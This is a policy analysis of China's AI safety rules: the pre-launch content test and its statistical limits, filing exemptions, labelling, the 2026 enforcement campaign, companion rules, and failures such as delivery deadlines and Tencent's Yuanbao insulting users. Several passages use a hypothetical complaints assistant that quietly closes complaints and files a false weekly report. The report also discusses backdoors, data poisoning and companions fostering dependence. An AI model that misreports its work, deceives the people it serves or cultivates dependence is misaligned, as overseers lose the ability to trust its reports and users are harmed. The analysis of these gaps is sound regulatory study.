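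The company picks at least 1,000 test questions at random and has people mark the model's answers. It also has software mark the answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, using keywords or a classification model (a program trained to sort text into categories). At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. This requirement applies to the model's output before any filtering, so the share of bad answers users see may be lower than in the test.

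A separate test covers refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health. The company therefore has to train the model to give acceptable answers on political subjects, because a model that avoids everything that sounds political can't pass.

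The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. At least 200 must relate to each of the eight risks in the first group, and at least 100 to each form of discrimination. The company can use the list to screen what users type, mark test answers and clean training data. It must reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then checks at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96% of them must be clean. It also uses software to check at least a tenth of all the data, and 98% of that sample must be clean.

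A few requirements in the 2025 standard go beyond content. Developers must look regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. They must also provide a channel for complaints, employ monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service and repeat their safety assessment after important updates. The standard adds "social governance" to the sensitive uses that need extra protection, which might cover the city's complaints assistant. But for most of these points, the suggested check is to read documents. For backdoors, the assessor checks that the company has a plan for finding them and a record of its searches.

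Under the 2024 document, a company can assess itself or hire an outside agency to do it. If it assesses itself, its legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of the legal review must sign the report. The legal representative may sign in two of these roles. A company that doesn't meet every requirement can still submit a report stating that it meets them in part, with its plan for meeting the rest.

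It is unclear how strictly the test binds companies. The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, although its introduction describes it as support for filing and registration. The 90% threshold is in the main text, but the size of the question bank, the refusal thresholds and the number of keywords are in an appendix labelled "for reference". The 2024 document included them in its main requirements. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

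### What a pass shows

The test is good at catching common faults of the kinds on the list. A model that gave forbidden answers to 15% of such questions would almost never score 90% on a random sample of 1,000. A model with a true failure rate of 11% would pass about one time in six, and the standard doesn't stop the company from drawing a new sample and trying again. A company that finds exactly 100 bad answers in 1,000 has passed, although the model's true failure rate could be nearly 12%.

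A fault that occurs once in a million answers is a different matter. The chance that it appears at all in 1,000 answers is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.1%.

If the company runs both samples of 1,000 and both refusal samples of 300, the chance of seeing a one-in-a-million fault rises to about 0.26%. If the fault did appear, the model would still pass, because one bad answer in 1,000 leaves the score at 99.9%. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 1,000 questions would rule out only faults that occur more than about three times in 1,000. A one-in-a-million fault is 3,000 times rarer, but at 100 million uses a day it would occur about 100 times a day.

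These calculations overstate the test's ability to catch a fault, because they assume the fault is as likely to occur under test as in ordinary use. The test questions are deliberately provocative, while most people ask a chatbot about everyday things. A fault that appears only after an hour of friendly conversation cannot occur in a test of single questions, however many the company asks.

The 90% threshold also applies to all 31 risks together. In a bank of 2,000 questions with the minimum of 40 on accuracy and helpfulness, a model could fail all 40 and still score about 98%. It could also fail all 50 questions on one political risk and score more than 97%. The refusal test provides a second check on political topics, but there is no second check for inaccurate medical or financial advice. A careful company would look at the scores for each risk separately, though the standard does not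 require it.

The standard sensibly recommends that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, but it doesn't require the final test to use questions that weren't in the training data. A high score may partly reflect training on the same questions, although the monthly updates should reduce this effect.

### What the test leaves out

Zou and Zhang write in an academic article that the Interim Measures are particularly concerned with the safety and security of information content. The test has the same emphasis. It can detect when a model repeats separatist slogans, insults an ethnic minority or reveals somebody's address, and the checks on data can find a polluted source before training begins. Some of these problems would matter to a safety researcher in any country.

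The 31 risks don't include deception by the model. The closest are "false and harmful information" and content that conflicts badly with "common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception". The complaints assistant's false weekly report doesn't contradict science or mainstream opinion. Someone marking the test could detect the lie only by comparing the report with the complaints, which the test doesn't supply.

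The same gap applies to unauthorised action. The person or program marking the test judges text, images, audio or video, so a model that behaves well in conversation can pass without being given a tool to misuse. This mattered less when nearly all the services were chatbots. In September 2026, the CAC announced that three services that run on phones, including YOYO Claw, had completed filing under the same Interim Measures, according to Yicai's *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026). The 2025 standard's special requirements for models on phones cover keyword filters, safety logs and updates, but do not limit what a model may do with the phone.

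The test also largely leaves out harm from long use. Providers must let guardians limit how long children use a service, and the Interim Measures require steps against overreliance by minors. Neither requirement involves measuring how a month of conversation with a flattering companion affects an adult. China adopted separate rules for humanlike companions in 2026, and the CAC's notice for September and October lists one such service among the new filings. These rules may eventually lead to a test better suited to detecting harm from long use.

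TC260 was aware of more serious dangers. In the 2024 document, it told companies to "exercise caution" towards AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. It attached no questions or thresholds to this advice, so a company could comply without doing anything specific. The 2025 standard omits the passage. This makes little practical difference, but the main standard for public AI services now doesn't mention deceptive AI.

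The standard sets a minimum, and a company may test for much more. A Chinese developer with a strong model has its own reasons to check whether the model lies or exceeds its instructions. Chinese and American developers both choose how to test for such behaviour, but Chinese companies must also pass a content test, which takes staff and time they might have spent looking for other faults.

### Who does not have to file

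Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a near-frontier model and experiment on it for months without filing. A Chinese company that sells a service only abroad is also exempt.

The exemption for internal use matters more for a deployment-first strategy, because much of the adoption that the AI Plus opinions call for never involves the public. A hospital might give its doctors an assistant that summarises patients' notes. A factory might let an agent order spare parts, and a tax office might use a model to choose which returns to inspect. None of these would have to be filed or pass the 31-risk test unless the organisation also offered the service to the public, though other laws, such as those on data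 and personal information, would still apply.

A public service also doesn't need to file if it has no influence on opinion. A tool that removes the background from holiday photos might be exempt, although the boundary is unclear. Such a service must still obey the rest of the Measures.

These exemptions make sense because filing every experiment would slow research and overload officials with paperwork, and a hospital assistant is unlikely to spread separatism. The rules focus on what large numbers of people read, because the state sees the greatest danger there. But an internal tool can cause harm without publishing anything, and its users may have less reason to doubt it than the public has to doubt a chatbot. Many of these tools run on models that a developer has already filed for a public service, so they benefit somewhat from that test. That assurance is weaker if the hospital downloads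 an open-weight model and retrains it on its own records.

### What regulators gain from the lists

Filing can help regulators learn about algorithms even if the test itself is weak. Sheehan and Du argue that before the registry existed, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know". The filings gave officials at least an outline of the country's influential algorithms, showed them where they lacked information and gave them a basis for demanding more. Sheehan and Du compare this to China's early attempts to control the internet, which looked clumsy and which many people called futile, until officials learned enough to tighten control.

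Later events support their 2022 argument. At that time, companies uploaded a security self-assessment whose contents are unknown. Less than two years later, TC260 had published a list of risks, a minimum number of questions and a pass mark. The CAC could add a test for deception or tool misuse in the same way, without a new law or agency, and the providers of more than a thousand services would have a reason to use it.

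Officials can also use the lists to find whom to contact about a model or application. Each filing belongs to a company with a responsible office, and providers must name the model used in each registered application. If researchers found a dangerous fault in a filed model, the CAC could identify the registered applications that depend on it and contact their providers. This might shorten the repair lag considerably. No American federal agency has a comparable list of public chatbots, so American officials would depend more on developers to trace their own customers. Europe differs less from China, since the European Union's Digital Services Act requires audits of the recommendation algorithms on large platforms.

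An inventory does much less to raise the reporting rate, because officials can use it only after someone has recognised a fault. The Interim Measures require providers to report illegal content they discover, and they give users a right to complain about services that break the rules. But they create no similar duty to report a model that misleads users in lawful language. A hospital that runs a retrained model for its own doctors doesn't appear on either list, so the CAC might not know whom to contact.

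## What do China's content and deep synthesis rules catch after launch?

After a Chinese AI service opens to the public, its provider must verify its users' identities, screen what they type and what the system produces, label the output and answer complaints. Most of these duties come from rules about deepfakes, and they work best for tracing a forged video or voice to the person who made it. Since July 2026, rules have also covered chatbots that make people emotionally dependent on them, which is much closer to an alignment failure than forgery is.

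### The Deep Synthesis Provisions

In 2019, an app called Zao let anyone in China put their own face on a film star's body using a single photograph. It became popular within days, and users noticed that its terms gave the company broad rights over their pictures. Regulators began to worry about face-swapping, and in January 2022 the CAC published draft rules (translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, 2022). The final version took effect on 10 January 2023 (translated in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, 2022). Its definition of deep synthesis includes question-and-answer dialogue, so the rules cover ordinary chatbots as well as deepfakes.

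Suppose the fraudster who clones a city official's voice uses a commercial voice app. The app's provider must verify his identity, for example through his phone number or identity card. Because the app edits voices, the provider must also prompt him to tell the official and get the official's consent, but a fraudster will ignore the prompt. The provider must review what he enters and what the app produces, by machine or by hand, against a library of features that mark illegal content. It must keep logs and label the recording. If it discovers the fraud, it must report it to the authorities and can suspend or close his account. It also has to run a complaints channel with published time limits for replies.

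If a pensioner reports the call to the police, they could use the provider's logs and identity check to trace the recording to the fraudster. This is an advantage over an anonymous service, but it disappears if the fraudster runs an open-weight voice model on his own computer, where no provider checks his identity or keeps a log.

The same duties do much less about the assistant that quietly closes residents' complaints. Verifying users' identities doesn't help, because no user did anything wrong. The logs might help an investigator reconstruct what happened, but only after somebody became suspicious. Providers must also review their algorithms periodically, which could uncover such a fault even if nobody had reported it, but the Provisions don't specify what the reviewers should look for.

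### How labels work

Labels have since become much more detailed. In fake recordings that drew over 120 million views, Lei Jun, head of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, appeared to complain about traffic jams and insult people, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. At the 2025 session of the National People's Congress, Lei called face-swapping and voice imitation a major area of illegal infringement. The CAC and three other agencies issued labelling measures that March, which took effect on 1 September.

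AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) sets out two kinds of label. People can see or hear explicit labels, such as a notice on a video's opening screen. Implicit labels are stored in the file's metadata and include the name of the service that made the content and a reference number for it. Yu Yonghe, who heads a technical bureau at the CAC, describes some of the designs in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Text can carry a small "AI" in the corner, like a trademark sign, and audio can carry the letters A and I in Morse code.

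When someone posts a file on a social media platform, the platform checks it in three steps:

1. If the metadata contains an implicit label, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
2. If there is no such label but the user declares that AI made the file, the platform tells viewers that it may be AI-generated.
3. If there is neither a label nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it tells viewers that it suspects the content is AI-generated.

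The third step matters most for deepfakes, since a person who wants to deceive people will usually remove the label and declare nothing, but it is also the weakest. Yu writes that platforms have no obligation to detect AI content, because many lack the technical ability. The CAC also decided against requiring digital watermarks, which are hidden in the content itself and harder to remove than metadata, because smaller platforms would struggle with them. A person can record a fake video off a screen, which leaves the original metadata behind, and post the recording as genuine. It would get no warning unless the platform chose to look for traces of AI and found some.

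Users can also legally get a file without the visible label by asking the service for one. The service may supply it if it explains the user's duty to label the file and keeps a log for at least six months. This suits a film studio, which would not want a notice across every shot, and the log could help police investigate if the file turns up in a fraud. When a platform catches an undeclared AI post, it may add a label, rank the post lower or suspend the account, a platform spokesperson told China Daily (2025).

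In the first four months, according to Yu, the main generation services labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and the main social media platforms added warnings to more than 220 million. The gap is mostly harmless, because people never post most of what a chatbot tells them. In an official survey one month after the measures took effect, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels and 60% thought the labels helped them identify AI content, but the survey did not test whether they could identify it.

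A label can show that AI made something, but not whether it is true. The complaints assistant's false weekly report, for example, could be correctly labeled as AI-generated.

### The 2026 campaign against AI misuse

In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against what it called "disorder" in AI applications. It reported the results in two notices. 新华网 carried the first, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), and 每日经济新闻 carried the second, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

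| | Phase one, April to early July | Phase two, to 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Unfiled models, weak filters, poisoned training data, missing labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors, fake engagement |
| Items removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalised | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Products penalised | Over 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products | Over 2,400 websites and apps |

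Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives the September figures without mentioning the phases. Those figures must cover only phase two, since the CAC had already counted more than 6 million removals by July. The two phases total more than 11.6 million items and 75,000 accounts.

Nearly all the examples in the September notice are misuse, in which the AI tools seem to have done what their users wanted. The CAC sorts the examples into seven groups, six of which consist of social media accounts. Some owners used AI to rewrite classic novels as lurid videos. Others faked disaster scenes, put celebrities' faces on vulgar dancers, or made disturbing cartoons for children. One group promoted software that runs accounts automatically and floods comment sections.

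The seventh group covers AI products themselves. On several platforms, AI characters had cover pictures, descriptions or conversations with sexual or other content harmful to minors. Some of these conversations may have been alignment failures, where the character produced content its developer had tried to prevent. In other cases, people probably used the character to have such conversations. The notice doesn't distinguish between these cases, and a regulator who only wants the content removed doesn't need to.

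Phase one dealt a little more directly with the AI systems themselves. The CAC removed nine open-source data sets and targeted data poisoning, in which someone plants false material so that a model will repeat it. Officials in Zhejiang province had companies improve how well their models judge meaning and run frequent regression tests, which check whether a change has brought back an old fault. The developer Zhipu built a system to detect users who reverse their apparent intentions partway through a conversation. These measures could make models more reliable, but they are still mainly meant to keep out forbidden or harmful content.

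The CAC also penalised well-known apps for missing labels, including ByteDance's video editor Jianying and its image and video generator Jimeng AI, according to Mills (2026) in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. Users have also faced penalties. 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) links to a report of an earlier action against 13,421 accounts over false, unlabelled AI content. A missing label shows that a company or user broke a rule, but little about how the model behaves.

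### Why the totals are not failure rates

The number of penalised products fell by more than four-fifths between the two phases, while the number of penalised accounts nearly doubled. The CAC had shifted its attention from unfiled products to the people who post AI content, so the fall is not evidence that Chinese AI products behaved better. Removals also depend on how many inspectors are working, what their software can recognise and how hard Beijing is pressing local officials. A filter that blocks a bad answer before anyone sees it makes the service safer without adding to the number of removals.

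Even the counts are uncertain. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, report that Shanghai's internet regulator announced on 26 June that it had removed more than 14,000 AI agents that broke the rules, about the same as the national total for all AI products in phase one. Either Shanghai accounted for nearly all of the national total or the two offices count differently.

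A rate calculated from such a total depends heavily on the denominator. If Yu's figures for late 2025 still held, the generation services would have labelled about 75 billion pieces of content in the two months of phase two, and the platforms would have put warnings on about 110 million. The 5.61 million removals would then equal one for every 13,000 pieces the services labelled, or one for every 20 the platforms put warnings on. Neither ratio is a failure rate, because many removed posts never carried a label and most chatbot answers never became posts.

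China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reports that China gained 98 million generative AI users in the first half of 2026, an increase of about 16%. Removals could also rise by a similar proportion for this reason, even if each user caused no more trouble than before.

A useful denominator is the number of times a particular fault could have occurred. For the complaints assistant, that is the number of complaints it has marked as resolved. Inspectors could take a random sample of 2,000 of these and compare them with the city's records. If nobody had dealt with 60 of them, the estimated fault rate would be 3%. Inspectors could then roughly estimate the reporting rate by checking how many of those 60 residents had reported the fault to someone able to fix it. To measure emotional dependence, they would need to follow a sample of users for months.

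Estimating how common faults are requires random sampling, because inspectors who look only where they expect trouble will overestimate the rate. OpenAI's researchers have used it to count faults per 100,000 ChatGPT replies, so the method is feasible. Chinese providers hold the same kind of records for their own chatbots, and some may already sample them privately. But the CAC's notices include no fault rates.

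Complaints from the public could help inspectors decide what to sample. The CAC opened a national channel for reports about AI during phase one, and Jiangsu province opened its own for five kinds of violation, including poisoned data and missing labels. But a resident whose complaint to the city had disappeared might not recognise the disappearance as an AI violation, and would probably just complain again.

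### The rules on emotionally interactive AI

On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on AI that imitates a human personality and offers continuing emotional interaction. The measures took effect on 15 July. The typical product is an AI companion, such as a virtual boyfriend or girlfriend. Of China's rules on AI in use, these are the closest to alignment because they deal with what the system does to its own user.

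The final text forbids providers from pandering to users so much that users become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. It also forbids psychologically manipulating users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Providers must monitor their systems and promptly correct systematic errors, and they must not make addiction or replacing human company a goal of the service.

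If a user seems extremely distressed, the system must respond with calming words and encourage the person to seek help. If the provider finds clear signs of suicide, self-harm or a serious financial loss, it must step in and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. It must remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use, and it may not keep the conversation going when someone asks to leave. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives, and children under 14 need consent from a parent or guardian for any other emotionally interactive service.

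A provider must assess the service's safety before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Major technical changes and risks to national security or the public interest also trigger an assessment. The provider sends the report to the provincial CAC office, which reviews the reports on paper each year and can inspect the company in person if necessary. Each report must cover the number of users, their ages, how long they use the service, and how the provider handles crises and complaints. Regulators could therefore use the reports to calculate rates such as crises per 100,000 users, which the campaign's totals can't show.

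The fines might not deter a large provider. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts them at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations, and up to twice as much if a violation harms someone's life or health. An order to stop the service would cost a large company far more.

The final version is mostly less strict than the draft of December 2025. The table draws on Singer and Sheehan's analysis of the draft, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (2026), and on a comparison of the two versions by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The draft's user thresholds come from a notice relayed by Webull, an investment platform.

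| Subject | Draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Humanlike AI that interacts emotionally with users | Only continuing emotional interaction; customer service, work and study tools are exempt if they don't offer it |
| Talk of suicide or self-harm | A person must take over the conversation | The provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent from each user | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
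| Minors | One protected mode; a guardian's consent for companionship services | Settings for different ages, consent under 14, no virtual partners or relatives |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings, without that ban |
| User numbers that trigger an assessment | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly | The same |

Concordia thinks the authorities dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to carry out at scale. Human takeover is a good example, because a service with millions of users would need trained staff at every hour. Jeremy Daum, a scholar whom Singer and Sheehan cite, also warned that a stranger suddenly joining a seemingly private conversation could make a crisis worse. The change may be an improvement, provided the emergency contact is someone the user trusts.

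The change to the training data rule more directly affects what providers can learn from use. Singer and Sheehan expected the CAC to soften this rule because almost all the companies use conversations to improve their models. The final version lets a provider learn from much of what users write but requires separate consent for the sensitive parts. These probably include many of the conversations that would reveal dependence or a crisis, so the rule protects users' privacy but makes faults somewhat harder to find.

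### What counts as dependence?

The narrower scope leaves out a lot of flattery. A work assistant that praises every bad business plan may bankrupt its user without offering any emotional companionship. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of TC260, has proposed three criteria for emotional interaction: the system actively recognises emotions, changes its answers based on what it recognises, and has a consistently empathetic style. Under his proposal, the rules would cover a conversation that met any two. An assistant that flatters everyone equally, without detecting their mood, would meet at most one.

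For systems within the measures' scope, it is difficult to tell when one panders too much. The measures set no threshold, and the listed contents of the safety assessment do not include a test of the model's tendency to flatter. TC260 has called for proposals for a supporting standard, which might add one. In the meantime, the companies that have to recognise dependence may also earn more from dependent users.

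Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for unclear definitions and a crude way of deciding who is vulnerable. They want regulators to consider a person's mental state and require risk testing in advance. Their point about vulnerability is strong, because a lonely or depressed 35-year-old may be at greater risk than a sociable pensioner. The 35-year-old gets the general protections but none of the extra ones for children and older people.

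The reminders may also fail to address dependence on AI companions. Liu Xiaochun, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Xinhua (2026) that systems should remind users who confuse virtual and real relationships that they are talking to a machine. Some users surely need this reminder, but others may already know that their companion is a machine and depend on it anyway.

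Part of the evidence behind these rules came from the United States. Singer and Sheehan write that by February 2026 no chatbot-linked suicide in China had been as widely publicised as the American cases, but that Chinese policy discussions often cited the lawsuit against Character.AI, an American companion service, over a Florida teenager's death. Chinese regulators could therefore act on failures revealed by mass use of American chatbots. A 2025 California law requires similar reminders, after three hours rather than China's two, and also lets people sue for damages. Such lawsuits can bring individual failures to public attention, while the Chinese measures provide for reports to provincial officials without requiring their publication.

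### Doubao and Qwen close their AI characters

ByteDance and Alibaba shut down the customised characters on Doubao and Qwen, two of China's largest chatbots, as the measures took effect. Users could give a chatbot a name, personality and way of speaking, and many had made tutors, role-playing characters or companions. The companies called these characters "agents", but China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) distinguishes them from agents that carry out tasks such as shopping or booking.

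Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* that Doubao told users on 3 July that the feature would close on 15 July because of "product function adjustments", and that Qwen announced a day later that it would disable humanlike and user-made characters on 10 July and its wider agent functions on 15 July. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao chatbot in June, according to The Next Web's *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026).

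Avoiding the new rules is the obvious motive, since the timing fits and Qwen's notice used the word "humanlike". But the measures still allow companions for adults, so the companies could have kept the feature and added the required protections. Liu Dingding, an internet commentator quoted by Ma and Zhang, suggested that they also wanted to prevent abuse by third parties and to spend less on features that earned little. These motives are compatible, because a feature that barely pays for itself becomes a poor investment once it also needs age checks, crisis staff and safety reports.

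ByteDance does not seem to have given up on AI companions. Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). Moving companion use there would let ByteDance apply the new duties to that app and avoid most of them for its general chatbot.

Within days of the announcements, the closure ended any harm the characters were causing inside Doubao and Qwen. That may have been the right result for a child attached to a virtual boyfriend. But neither company announced finding a fault in its model or changing how the model behaves. If the model tends to encourage dependence, it could still do so in the companion app, or in an ordinary Doubao conversation where someone asks it to play a part.

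Some users objected to the closure on social media because they were losing a long-time companion, and others protested about their chat histories. These users might never have filed a complaint while the service was running. Their reactions show attachment but not necessarily harm. Researchers could have learned more by interviewing users before the closure and again some months later.

The old conversations would also have been valuable evidence of how often the characters encouraged dependence. Ma and Zhang report that Doubao would delete them permanently on 15 October. Chen reports that they would disappear from the app and that ByteDance would then handle them under its privacy policy, which might allow it to keep some. Deletion protects people who confided in a chatbot, but it also destroys that evidence.

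The move to a separate app could make dependence easier to observe. If the app has more than 100,000 monthly users, ByteDance must report their ages and hours of use to the provincial regulator, and those figures would no longer include people who use Doubao only for tasks like finding recipes. But the figures would cover only users who follow the link to the separate app. If someone rebuilds a lost companion with an open-weight model on a home computer, there is no provider to count the hours or call an emergency contact.

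## Which failures has everyday use in China exposed?

Everyday use in China has mostly exposed AI faults that anyone can recognise on sight. A children's watch gave an answer that insulted Chinese people, a popular chatbot swore at a user, and about a hundred driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the road. Each became public within about a day. Food delivery software also set deadlines that riders often met by breaking traffic rules, but this fault showed up only as a pattern and took years to become a national scandal.

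### Delivery deadlines

Meituan and Ele.me were China's two leading food delivery platforms in the late 2010s. When a customer placed an order, their software chose a rider, planned the route and set a deadline. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a six-month investigation into how this system affected riders. Chuang (2020), a left-wing journal about China, translated it into English.

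A former manager of a Meituan delivery station recalled that the platform's time limit for a three-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Late riders lost pay, and for freelancers a one-minute delay halved the fee. One rider in Shanghai estimated that he would deliver half as many orders a day if he obeyed every traffic law. Many riders ran red lights or rode against the traffic instead.

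This probably also made some of the platforms' enormous amount of feedback from use misleading. They refine their software with records of past deliveries, and a trip that a rider finished on time by running three red lights looks like evidence that the deadline was reasonable. Some riders also marked orders as delivered while still waiting for an elevator.

It is debatable whether this was an alignment failure. The companies wanted fast, cheap deliveries and presumably did not want injured riders. If so, the software was optimized for a target that left out something its owners cared about, which is a simple kind of alignment failure. A harsher view is that managers knew the risk and accepted it. An Ele.me station supervisor told *Renwu* that staff intervened manually at busy times to keep every rider working at the limit. If the companies intended that pressure, the fault lay in their aims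 and not in the software.

The bad directions are easier to classify as a plain error. Meituan's navigation sent riders through walls and over bridges closed to scooters, and one rider's screenshot showed a route running against traffic for nearly two kilometres. A blogger who worked as a rider for a few days found that the app was giving her walking directions.

Shanghai's police had signs of the danger by 2017, when they recorded a death or injury among delivery riders every two or three days. The University of Hong Kong's *Food Delivery Platform* reports 325 accidents involving riders in the city in the first half of 2019, with five deaths. These counts measure different things and don't account for the growing number of riders, so they don't show how much of the danger came from delivery deadlines. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had studied riders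 since 2017, told *Renwu* that shrinking deadlines were the most important cause.

The companies responded within a day of the article. Sixth Tone's *After Viral Exposé, China’s Takeout Platforms Vow to ‘Do Better’* puts the workforce at more than 6 million couriers. It reports that Ele.me promised a button for customers willing to wait five or ten minutes longer, and that Meituan promised riders an eight-minute buffer. Some people online doubted that these changes would help, because riders might use the extra minutes to take more orders.

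A fuller remedy came slowly. In July 2021 seven government agencies told platforms to relax their deadlines and not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders, according to Xinhua's *Chinese market regulator improves protection of food delivery workers* (2021). Sixth Tone pointed out that the agencies did not specify any penalties. That September, a year after the investigation, Meituan revealed new details of how it set delivery times (Caixin Global, *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set*). In December 2024 it promised to replace fines for lateness with a points system by the end of 2025, according to TechNode's *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties* (2024). The points system may not remove the pressure on riders, one of whom told China Daily that late deliveries would lower her service score and therefore her wages.

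In August 2026, nearly six years after *Renwu* described delivery riders running red lights, Meituan and two other platforms announced that they would stop counting the time riders spend waiting at them. Meituan used to estimate that time from offline data and predictions. It now combines live traffic-light data with the rider's position, and it expects the system to cover more than a million riders by the end of the year, according to Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026).

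A test before launch could easily have caught the bad directions, since one rider following them on a scooter would have reached the wall. The problem with the deadlines was harder to catch because they tightened after the software was in use. The platforms would have had to keep paying a few riders to obey every traffic law, and check how often those riders were late.

### An insulting watch

On 21 August 2024 a parent in China posted a reply from a children's smartwatch made by the security company 360. A girl had asked the watch whether Chinese people were the cleverest in the world. The reply included remarks about the size of Chinese people's eyes and noses, and claims that stupid Chinese people were the stupidest in the world and that Westerners had invented all high technology. China Media Project's *China's AI Hallucination Challenge* (2024) translates much of the answer.

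Zhou Hongyi, 360's founder, replied on social media the same day. According to VOA, he said the answer was not strictly AI-generated, because the watch had taken it from public websites. Other cases followed. *Chinese Children’s AI Watches Spout Offensive and False Content* (2024), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, also covers devices from Xiaomi and Little Genius. Some of their answers slandered Mao Zedong or denied the Nanjing Massacre. The manufacturers blamed outside data or unofficial software, removed the content and promised better filters.

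The answer the girl received was false and insulting, so it was a plain error. It also broke content rules, which probably partly explains why the response to the incident was so quick. The number of children who received such answers is unknown.

A tester could have found the fault in an afternoon. Insults based on ethnicity are among the 31 risks that companies must test for before launching a public generative AI service. But if Zhou's account is right, testing a language model would have missed the fault, because the insult came from a web page. Testers would have needed to test the watch itself, and keep testing it, because the web pages it drew on could change at any time.

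### A rude chatbot

Yuanbao is a chatbot from Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, and tens of millions of people use it every day. On 2 January 2026 a user of the social media platform RedNote complained that it had insulted him twice in two hours while he was asking it to fix code. It had told him to "get lost" and called one request "dumb". Tencent apologised the next day, blamed a "low-probability anomaly" and said, based on its logs, that no human had written the replies. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026), reprinting a South China Morning Post article, found no earlier reports of such insults from Yuanbao.

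Tencent promised to investigate and improve the model. About six weeks later, on Chinese New Year's Eve, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive picture and tried several times to correct the result. The last version replaced the greeting with an obscene insult to his mother. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) reports that this time Tencent blamed abnormal output in multi-turn conversations. Either the first fix had failed or it had covered only the coding case.

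Tencent's term "low-probability" is too vague to show how often the fault occurred. Tens of millions of people use Yuanbao each day, so even at one reply per person, a fault affecting one reply in a million would produce at least ten insults a day. Most recipients might laugh or close the app, and very few would record the screen.

The two insults in two hours are more informative. If every reply had the same one-in-a-million chance of being abusive, a user who had just received one insult would have about a one in 10,000 chance of another in the next 100 replies. More likely, something in that conversation greatly raised the chance of an insult. Both episodes involved repeated requests to change the same piece of work, and the model may have learned from human writing that people can get angry at such requests.

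That would make the fault hard to find with single questions but fairly easy with long, irritating conversations. Developers could have a second chatbot play a customer who is never satisfied, then search the transcripts for abusive replies. Tencent may already do something similar, but the public explanations don't describe its tests.

Nobody intended the insults, but there is no sign that the model was pursuing a goal with them, so "plain error" fits better than "alignment failure". It is still a borderline case, because the model's developer had presumably trained it to avoid such behavior. It is also unclear whether Yuanbao counts as a modest system. Alongside its own Hunyuan model, Tencent had offered DeepSeek's R1 in Yuanbao since early 2025, when R1 was close to the frontier.

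A smaller case in May 2026 followed the same course. A user of the Feiya accounting app recorded buying clothes for their father, and the app compared them to funeral clothes. According to the OECD's *AI Accounting App Issues Offensive Comments, Causing User Distress* (2026), some people cancelled their memberships, and the company apologised and made urgent fixes.

### The Xiaomi crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. The car's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible, had been on for 17 minutes.

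Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Kills Three* (2025) reports the sequence of events from the car's data. Roadworks had diverted the traffic. At 10:44:24 p.m. the system detected obstacles, issued a warning and began to slow down from about 116 km/h. The driver took control one second later. Between one and three seconds later, the car hit the barrier at 97 km/h. At 116 km/h a car travels 32 metres every second, so the driver had very little road left to understand the warning, brake and steer.

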